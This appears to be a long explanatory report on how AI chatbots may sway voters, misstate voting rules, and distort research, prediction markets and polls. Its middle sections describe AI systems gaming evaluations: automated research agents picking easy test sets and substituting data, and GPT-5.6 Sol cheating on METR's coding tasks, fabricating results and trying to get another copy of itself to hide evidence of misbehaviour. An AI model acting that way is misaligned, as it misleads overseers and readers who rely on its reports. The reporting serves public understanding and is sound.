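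Fisher and colleagues deliberately slanted chatbots in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). Some of their 299 participants used a chatbot with liberal or conservative instructions, and others used a neutral one. The participants could ask it anything while they formed opinions on unfamiliar policies or, in the role of a mayor, divided money between services such as schools and policing. Those who used a slanted chatbot tended to move towards its side, even when they belonged to the other party. The experiment was small, and the policies were obscure enough that most people had no opinion to defend. Voters are in a similar position with the minor offices on a long American ballot. Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for candidates whom local newspapers no longer cover (*Voters are increasingly using AI chatbots to fact-check and compare candidates*).

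Chatbots also adjust their answers to the user. Tech Brew (2025) describes research on the 2024 election in which models' answers changed to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that a chatbot may pick out information that supports a voter's existing views, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Rand also said that AI tends to mirror its users' biases. If mirroring is the main effect, chatbots would harden opinions on both sides and change few votes, which is a different danger from a slant towards one party.

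For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini listed candidates who matched the stated politics. A chatbot that correctly names the most left-leaning candidate for a voter who wants one has helped that voter, and it would be a stretch to call that manipulation. But a list based on wrong information could mislead the voter.

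NPR reports that campaigns and influence operations now write web pages specifically for chatbots to find and repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, warned that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may reflect "who worked hardest to get into it".

### Wrong answers about how to vote

Being given the wrong registration deadline can prevent someone from voting, even if it doesn't change their opinions. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several organisations tested chatbots on questions about voting procedures such as this.

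de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting in ten states. Their employer, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), studies extremism and disinformation. For each state they wrote 15 ordinary questions and five that contained false or misleading claims, such as claims about voting by non-citizens. They asked everything in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. The team had prepared a complete answer to each ordinary question from official sources, and seven analysts compared the models' answers with it.

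In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, at 61%. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November. Every model did worse in Spanish, and only 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. DeepSeek's V4 Pro fell from 64% in English to 40% in Spanish.

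The models handled false claims much better. All six usually rejected them, and none agreed with more than 4% of them. De la Fuente and colleagues cite an August 2026 Brennan Center brief, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?*, as consistent with this result. Hendrix (2026) interviewed one of the brief's authors that month in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Chatbots seem to do well with famous myths, which many journalists have already debunked, but badly with a county's current postal voting rules, which may appear on only one official page and may have changed since the last election.

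In a later audit in October, closer to polling day, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven chatbot and search products. According to NPR, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have caused someone to miss a deadline, come on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked about Michigan's fourth congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

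Other audits produced very different numbers, partly because the organisations counted different things. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The non-profit States United found that verifiable errors by ChatGPT and Google's AI disappeared between autumn 2025 and early 2026.

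| Audit | What counted as a fault | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| IFPG, all questions, from NPR | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 12% |
| IFPG, voting questions, from NPR | Outdated or inaccurate answer about voting | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | The same, or an incomplete answer | 29% |
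| Forum AI, from The Star | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, from The Star | A failure of accuracy, balance or choice of sources | 90% |

The most encouraging result in the table calls for caution because States United's first round covered six states and its follow-up covered only three, according to CyberScoop. An answer can also mislead without containing an error, as when ChatGPT left candidates out of nearly 90% of its answers about races for governor. The two audits that asked the most similar questions, by ISD and IFPG, found similar error rates for voting rules, and those rates are probably the most useful figures. But ISD chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so chatbots would probably make fewer errors nationwide.

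An Anthropic spokesman objected to IFPG's method, telling NPR that part of the audit used an interface for software developers, where some of Claude's main safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared this interface with the public website and found similar results. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own work, which tested five of its six models through such an interface. They also acknowledged asking each question only once. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers and was continuing to test them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published election policies before the midterms. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should avoid manipulating users or hiding relevant facts.

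Chatbots have probably become more accurate since the last presidential election. In early 2024, testers rated more than half of the answers from five models as inaccurate. Google's Gemini got nearly two-thirds wrong (Fortune, 2024), and Claude got almost half wrong (Proof News, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*). But people use chatbots more now, so a smaller share of wrong answers could still mislead more voters.

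### How many votes a chatbot could move

Suppose 1,000,000 people vote in an election with two candidates, and 50,000 of them talk to a chatbot that favours one candidate. Half of these, or 25,000, oppose that candidate. If 1 in 25 of the opponents switches, roughly the American rate, the candidate gains 1,000 votes and the rival loses 1,000. The gap between them changes by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. Persuading someone to vote who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the gap by only one vote.

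The result depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has measured well in a real election:

| What changes | Net number of switchers | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.2 points |
| 1 in 10 opponents switches, as in Canada and Poland | 2,500 | 0.5 points |
| Only 10,000 voters talk to the chatbot | 200 | 0.04 points |
| Only a third of the switchers keep their new view until polling day | 333 | 0.07 points |
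| A rival chatbot reaches half as many people | 500 | 0.1 points |
| 500,000 voters use the chatbot, but only 1 in 250 opponents switches | 1,000 | 0.2 points |

None of these shifts would have changed the result of Poland's 2025 presidential election, which Karol Nawrocki won by about 1.8 points, but any of them would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of almost six million. A small persuasive effect therefore matters mainly in very close elections, and a campaign that knows which districts are close can concentrate its efforts there.

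The last row describes a weak slant in an assistant that half of all voters use. This slant moves as many votes as a strongly partisan chatbot with a tenth of the audience. The assistant already has its audience, while the partisan chatbot still has to attract voters. A campaign can also respond to a rival's chatbot by building its own, but neither campaign can easily cancel out a slant in a popular assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that even if both sides can use the best AI, its developer can decide which positions it will argue for.

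Chatbots can also keep people from voting by giving them wrong answers about how to vote. Suppose that 100,000 of the million voters ask a chatbot how to vote and that 5.9% of them, or 5,900 people, get an answer that could mislead them. If 1 in 20 of those fails to vote as a result, 295 people lose their vote. This changes the margin only if more of them would have voted for one candidate than for the other. If they would have split 60% to 40%, one candidate would lose 59 more votes than the other, and the margin would change by about 0.006 percentage points. A change that small would hardly ever affect who wins. However, the errors can affect some groups of voters more than others, as the gap between English and Spanish answers shows.

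### What experiments leave out

All these calculations use switching rates from people who agreed to take part in a study, usually for money. In the 2026 experiments against human experts, a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. Few people would spend that long arguing with a campaign's chatbot in their own time. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University who was not involved in the election experiments, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside such studies it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". The people most willing to engage may already agree with the candidate.

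The objection is weaker for assistants that people already use. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by NPR. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2026) estimates that as many as 13% of eligible British voters used AI in the week before the 2024 general election to look up political information relevant to their choice. In the paper's experiments, people learned as much from a chatbot as from searching the web. So the largest audience for political AI is people with questions, and on average the answers leave them better informed.

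The opinions people express after talking to a chatbot also predict their votes only imperfectly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions and found that AI could persuade people to act as well as change their opinions. But the effects on opinions did not necessarily match the effects on actions, and the dense factual arguments that changed opinions most were less effective at getting people to act. An experiment that measures only opinions could therefore overestimate or underestimate a chatbot's effect on votes.

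Participants in most experiments also hear from only one side. In a campaign, a voter who has just heard 37 claims for one candidate will soon see an advertisement for the other. Vargiu and Nai consider it realistic to estimate that political advertising in general shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chatbots may have a larger effect, but both parties can buy them. Campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so one-sided persuasion may become rare in important races.

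Observers of real elections have so far found little effect from AI. The Munich Security Conference judged that AI disinformation had a negligible impact in 2024, when more than 60 countries voted, although many people had predicted a flood of convincing fakes. It attributed this to laws, company rules, campaign norms, voters' habits and the limits of the technology, but expected the risks to grow. The judgement was mainly about fake images, audio and text, which are more like ordinary propaganda than like a long conversation.

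An election result cannot reveal a small AI effect. A typical poll of 1,000 people can be wrong by three points for each candidate, so it cannot detect a chatbot that moves the margin by 0.2 points. The observations from 2024 rule out an AI effect large enough to dominate an election, but they fit almost every row of the table of switchers.

The midterm audits leave a similar gap for November 2026, because they tested chatbots' answers before the election but not what voters did with them. State records of who voted could help close it. Political scientists have used these records for decades to test whether letters and phone calls raise turnout. Researchers could encourage a random half of a large group to ask a chatbot how to vote, correct any wrong answers before they did harm, and then check whether that half voted at a higher rate than the other. The records would not show whether the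 chatbot changed whom anyone voted for, because the ballot is secret.

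## How automated research can mislead the people who rely on it

Regulators, voters and investors depend on research to find out what AI systems are doing, and AI systems now carry out some of that research. An agent can choose a question, gather data, run the analysis and write the paper, and another model can review it. An error at any of these stages can produce a wrong result that still looks sound.

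A wrong result can come from error, reward hacking or deliberate deception, and the difference matters. An error is an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong sign in a formula, that gains the system nothing. Reward hacking is scoring well on the measured goal by means the designers did not want. In deliberate deception, a system tells people something that its own reasoning or records contradict, or hides what it has done. An agent that openly reports a high score on a test that was far too easy has hacked its reward without deliberately deceiving anyone, but a reader who does not know how easy the test was will still form a false belief.

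### How a search for good results produces false ones

Suppose a company asks an agent to find a fertiliser that makes wheat grow faster, and the agent tries 20 that do nothing. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5% of the time. Each useless fertiliser has a 95% chance of failing this test. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to work. If the agent reports only that one, its paper will wrongly conclude that the fertiliser works, even though the calculation in it is correct.

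Lowering the threshold for each fertiliser from 5% to 0.25% reduces the chance of any false success to about 5%. But whoever sets the threshold has to know that there were 20 tests. Repeating the winning test on fresh plants works even without that knowledge, since a useless fertiliser has only a 5% chance of succeeding again.

In machine learning, researchers train a program on one set of examples and score it on another, the test set, which they are supposed to keep for the final evaluation. Suppose a program averages 70% and its score typically varies by 2 points from run to run. The best of 20 runs will usually score nearly 74%. An agent rewarded for test accuracy can gain those points by reporting only its best run, without improving the program, and it may gain more by choosing an easier test set. Human researchers do both too, but an agent can do them much faster.

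### Two systems that write papers on their own

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested for such habits in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can both turn a short task description into a finished paper. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, for example that a string must contain exactly three triangles. The researchers invented the task so that the language models inside the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

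Researchers gave two automated research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, a list of 20 test sets with meaningless names, in random order, and asked each system to pick four. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each set, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the figure was 18%, about what random picking would give. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy sets, but in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list.

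The researchers also tested whether systems peeked at the test answers. They mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that even a program that had found the true rule should score only about 80% or 70%. In 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100% three times and 97% once. It had replaced the data with a sample of them or with examples it had made up, rather than peeking at the answers, and the finished papers did not always mention the substitution.

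The clearest reward hacking occurred when the systems chose which experiment to take forward. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments and swapped their test scores so that the worst experiment had the best score. They left all the other results unchanged. The AI Scientist v2 then picked the worst experiment in 49% of trials, up from 0% before the swap, and Agent Laboratory picked it in 10%, up from 1%.

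Nobody had told either system to make its results look better than they were. When the researchers gave the systems two equally valid measures of success, they found no sign that the systems deliberately reported whichever looked better. The swap worked because the designers had let the part of the system that chooses between experiments see the test scores.

Someone who reads only the finished paper has little chance of noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor a set of projects, half of which had one of these faults. The auditor judged 51% of the projects correctly from the paper alone, barely better than chance, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. With the logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if only one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of the flagged projects would have a fault,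 so people would still have to check them. The researchers planted some of the faults themselves, and naturally occurring ones may be harder to find.

### Agents that could do the engineering but not the research

Honest agents can also produce bad research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers about AI. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

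The agents surveyed the literature and did all the engineering, from debugging crashing machines to running hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The problems began early, when the agents were deciding what to investigate. One had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after five hours. The other was looking for signs inside a model that the model's data had changed. When the few it tried failed, it argued that no such sign could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". An experiment that finds nothing may have been too small, but a reader without the reviewer's months of experience might have accepted the negative result.

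Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward hacking. The agents tended to drop their more exciting claims when the evidence didn't support them, although 7 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to cherry-pick. Five times, a subordinate agent misreported or made up a result, and each time the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check, caught it.

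This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, the agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft either. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, and that agent too reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one. The same model had behaved very differently in another test.

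### A model that cheated on its test

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

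METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
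|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A company that published only the last one would have overstated the most cautious estimate more than twentyfold without making an arithmetic error. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it notes that the wording of instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

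Exploiting the scorer is reward hacking, but some of the model's behaviour went further. OpenAI reported to METR that the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In its safety document for the model, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results", R&D World reported. The attempts to hide evidence are fairly good evidence of deception, because an ordinary mistake would not explain them, but the published details are too thin to show how often it happens. METR was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was open enough for OpenAI to catch. It would worry more about a later model with a much cleaner record, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

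The model may have cheated for METR and not for Kirgis and colleagues because METR's tasks had an automatic scorer that a model could satisfy without doing the work, while the research project had no hidden answer to steal. One research run is not enough to be sure.

### Reviewers that notice a problem and accept the paper

Reviewers are supposed to catch problems from earlier stages of research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 write papers about AI experiments that never took place, and had three other OpenAI models review them. The researchers had first tested the reviewers on 200 real submissions to a large AI conference and set the pass mark to match, as closely as possible, the conference's acceptance rate of just under a third.

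| What the fake paper did | Accepted | At least one reviewer questioned its integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed extraordinary gains | 67% | 40% |
| Added elaborate statistics | 54% | 32% |
| Polished its presentation | 44% | 31% |
| Hid a gap in a proof | 35% | 34% |
| Chose comparisons that favoured it | 32% | 35% |
| All of these | 52% | 52% |

With a slightly lower pass mark, the AI reviewers accepted 82% of the fake papers that claimed extraordinary gains. Reviewers often raised a concern about a paper and still scored it high enough to be accepted. One of the three models, o4-mini, did this for at least half of the papers it had flagged, whichever method the fake paper used. Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication raised the share of papers with at least one warning from 57% to 86%, but it also raised the share accepted from 28% to 44%. Jiang and colleagues recommend that a warning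 should block acceptance unless a senior human reviewer overrules it.

These reviewers were 2025 models that could not run code or search the literature, and no people took part. The AI reviewers that Kirgis and colleagues used seem better, since they raised many of the faults the human experts later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

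Human review is not very reliable either. Kirgis and colleagues note that in 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

Even a good reviewer needs time to read new research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in 372 families of related results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within 24 hours. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports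 that OpenAI also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said that an internal audit had found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Nothing suggests that this was more than an error.

The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 15 years. OpenAI's guide to the collection is about 40 pages long, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of summaries overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a machine-checked proof, Infobae reports.

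Selective publication can also mislead readers. OpenAI set the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Suppose, for illustration, that the model solved 300 of them and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for only 2% of the other 3,700. If all of these were published, 74 of the 374 results, about a fifth, would be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

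Press reports conflicted on how much the results had been checked. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described the breakthroughs as confirmed by an advisory group of mathematicians, but added that mathematicians still need to assess the results. International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. Asking another AI doesn't settle whether a proof is correct. According to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, Melissa Lee of Monash University put one of the prominent results to GPT-5.6 Sol, which called it a serious hallucination, but that answer doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

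### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof includes the definitions, the statement and every step of the argument. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules of logic, so it would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. Readers do not have to trust the model that wrote the proof, and a valid proof remains valid however many other attempts failed.

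OpenAI had used this check more thoroughly in August, when it released ten results with a complete Lean proof for each. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped write them up and translate them into Lean.

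The guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. For example, Lean's subtraction for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never goes below zero, so 3 − 10 equals 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that subtracting 10 from some whole number below 10 gives zero, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A specialist would spot this at once, but a similar mistake can be hard to see in a long chain of definitions. A statement with contradictory assumptions is also easy to prove but worthless, because anything follows from a contradiction. So someone has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually much shorter than the proof.

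Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that a Lean proof also does not establish that a result is new or important. More than half of OpenAI's main results had no Lean proof, and on 29 November Infobae still put the share that did at 42%. Specialists have to read the rest to confirm them independently, and Buzzard expects the community to take time to accept the results.

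Most fields outside mathematics have no equivalent of a proof checker. A proof checker can confirm that a formula for a drug's effect follows from certain assumptions, but not that any patients took the drug or that a survey's respondents existed. Rerunning the code of a machine-learning paper may reproduce its best score without revealing that the agent left out 19 other runs. To check a result in medicine or economics, people have to repeat the observations, which can take years.

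### Correct results that nobody understands

A result can also be correct without anyone understanding it. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued that AI tools can make scientists think they understand more than they do. Scientists may believe they can explain something because a tool predicts it well. They may also believe they are exploring every possible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tool. And they may treat the tool as objective, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its makers. If many laboratories adopt the same tools, scientists could understand less even as they publish more.

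Some evidence from 2026 fits this argument. The agent that settled on an approach after five hours still produced a long and thorough paper, which could easily make readers think it had explored the question widely. Lee reported that a senior colleague could not understand OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

But scientists relied on results they could not check long before language models existed. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that spheres pack most densely when stacked like a pyramid of oranges. After years of work, the referees were 99% certain that the proof was correct but could not verify all the computer calculations. Hales and his colleagues completed a machine-checked version in 2014. Mathematicians can also study a correct but unreadable proof until somebody finds a clearer one. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas spoke enthusiastically of "a new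 era" when discussing OpenAI's release, Infobae reports.

Messeri and Crockett based their argument on research about how people think, and did not measure how using AI affects scientists. An illusion of understanding also requires people to believe that they understand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of OpenAI's manuscripts AI slop, did not have that illusion. The danger is probably greater for readers outside the field, such as an official who receives a fluent summary of a study and cannot judge the work behind it.

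## Why a system built for finance or research might affect an election

A trading program gains from an election only if the result changes its reward, which it often could, because governments set the taxes, tariffs and regulations that affect what companies are worth. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion in shares that would be worth 5% more if a certain party won. Each percentage point added to that party's chance of winning is then worth $500,000 to the fund on average. A program that runs the fund for profit therefore has an incentive to help the party, provided it can reach voters and plans as far ahead as polling day. The trading programs in the earlier experiments neither reached voters nor planned that far ahead.

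### How bets become a quoted probability

A trading system has a more direct stake in an election when it holds a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. People trade these contracts on prediction markets, the best known of which are Polymarket and Kalshi. Politics made up 32% of all trading on Polymarket and 4% on Kalshi, according to Pew Research Center figures up to April 2026. News outlets commonly report a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance of winning, so anyone who can move the price can change the reported chance.

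On Manifold, a smaller site that mostly uses play money, a formula sets the price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) explains a simple version. Suppose the site holds a pool of 1,000 "yes" shares and 1,000 "no" shares. The price of a yes share is the number of no shares divided by the total, or 50 cents. When a trader pays $105.50, the site adds 105.5 shares of each kind to the pool. It then gives the trader yes shares from the pool until the number of yes shares left times the number of no shares is again 1,000,000. The trader gets 201 yes shares, and the price rises to 55 cents.

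If the candidate's real chance is still 50%, those 201 shares are worth $100.50 on average, so the trader has moved the published probability by five points for an expected loss of only about $5. Polymarket matches buyers with sellers, as a stock exchange does, so the cost there depends on how many people are willing to take the other side of the trade.

### How long a false price lasts

Other traders can make money by betting against a false price, which should push it back. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) found that this usually happened quickly. On 15 October 2004, one trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election that the price fell from 54 to 10, on a scale of 100, in three minutes. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price had recovered enough that there was no statistically clear effect. A slower attack the month before affected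 the price for about 45 minutes.

Rhode and Strumpf also studied the New York betting market of 1880 to 1944, where party operatives bet openly. Newspapers sometimes accused them of manipulating the odds. The price moves around those accusations mostly faded within days, though they seem to have lasted longer in state and city races. Nobody can now tell which accusations were true, so the economists added an experiment on a university-run market during the 2000 presidential campaign. They made 11 trades in randomly chosen directions, worth $3,116 in total, about 2% of all trading. Half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours and the rest within twelve.

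A short-lived attack can still succeed as publicity. The October 2004 trader invested about $20,000 and got widespread press coverage. A full-page advertisement in the Wall Street Journal cost $200,000 at the time.

Rasooly and Rozzi found effects that lasted much longer. In 817 Manifold markets, they randomly raised the price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at 10 points and was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. In a smaller follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, the gap also shrank but remained when the measurements ended after about a week.

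The results probably differ because the markets were different. The 2004 attack targeted a market on a famous race, where a 44-point fall in three minutes was obviously strange. The average Manifold market had 27 traders, who might reasonably think a five-point rise meant that somebody had new information. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, a false price lasts longer the more traders revise their beliefs towards the market price. Markets where traders could check the price against another forecasting site reversed 47% of the shift in a week, compared with 23% for other markets, although chance could explain the difference.

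Simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) suggest that a single bettor would need about 40% of all the money in a prediction market to distort its price seriously, though the threshold depends on the simulation's settings.

Moving a prediction market's odds and getting the move into the news costs about as much in obscure markets as in prominent ones, according to *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026). The odds in obscure races should take less money to move, because little is bet on them. On Kalshi, 50 of the 470 congressional races of 2026 attracted 95% of the money, according to ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). But journalists rarely quote the odds in races that few people follow. Ibrahim and Zaki linked 173.7 million trades to 6,990 news articles from 2024 and 2025, then divided the typical cost of a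 five-point move by the share of such moves that the press cited. For example, if a move costs $50,000 and journalists cite one in 16, the cost per cited move is $800,000. The actual figure was between $700,000 and $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets.

The fund with $500,000 at stake on each point could afford that sum, and it would keep contracts worth part of the money. But spending it would not guarantee coverage. Journalists cited a market's odds about 33% more often than usual after a sharp move, and the same news may have caused both the move and the articles. Ibrahim and Zaki do not claim that any of the moves was manipulation.

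### Whether odds change votes

A higher quoted probability helps the fund's party only if it changes what voters do. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that some voters join the apparent winner while others lose interest in a race that looks settled, and that journalists treat the odds as a sign of momentum. The argument is theoretical, and the two effects on voters can oppose each other. In experiments published in 2020, Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes found that showing people a candidate's chance of winning made them more certain of the result and less willing to vote in a simulated election game. A program that pushed up its candidate's odds might therefore keep some of that candidate's supporters at home. Researchers have not yet shown that a move in betting odds changed the result of a real election.

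Software already does much of the trading in prediction markets. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, reports that many of Polymarket's most profitable accounts appear to be automated. They profit by trading quickly and exploiting inconsistent prices, which does not require influencing events.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on real markets, including political ones, for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi. On Polymarket, where they started later, they lost 1.1% on average. Their bets were too small to move prices, and they could only trade, search the web and take notes, so they had no way to influence the events they bet on. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes another agent that traded on a live Polymarket account under tighter control. Ordinary software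 chose the size of each bet, and the language model could not override it. AI systems therefore do trade on political events with real money, but the idea that they might go on to manipulate the odds or the vote is still conjecture.

### Polls with invented respondents

Research affects elections through the politicians and journalists who cite it, and they may do so long before anyone finds a mistake. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank slightly, on average, when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians in Europe and America used the finding to argue for spending cuts. Three years later, Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found a spreadsheet error and questionable data choices, and calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. No AI was involved, but an automated research system could make such a mistake just as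 easily.

Opinion polls reach voters more directly, and AI can corrupt them by submitting fake responses. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a language-model agent that fills in online surveys as an invented person with a consistent background and opinions. It passed 99.8% of the standard checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls taken just before the 2024 presidential election.

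So few fake replies are needed because the polls were so close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a candidate with a one-point lead has 15 more supporters than the rival, so 16 fake replies reverse the order. That lead is well within the poll's margin of error, so a careful reader would not have treated it as a prediction. Reversing a six-point lead would take 91 fake replies, and shifting an average of many polls would mean corrupting a lot of them.

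Westwood instructed his agent to give biased answers, so his result is evidence about deliberate misuse. However, an agent could also distort a poll when the person running it only wants the survey fees. Westwood puts the usual payment for a survey at about $1.50, thirty times what the agent costs to run. Suppose that 950 real people split evenly between two candidates, and 50 more replies come from agents run for the fees. If the underlying model leans toward candidate A and 40 of the 50 replies choose A, the poll shows A with a three-point lead that does not exist. Verasight, a survey company, agrees in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025) that agents answer questions differently from people, but it also argues that solutions exist.

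Other survey researchers think the alarm is premature. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates his case and mixes up separate risks. The journal that published his study rejected their reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study that found they were not yet doing so. Natalia Pinzón of the University of California, Davis, who was not involved in the study, called it rigorous but considers coordinated fraud by people part of a broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in filling out surveys for money, in which many apparent bots turned out to be people with poor English.

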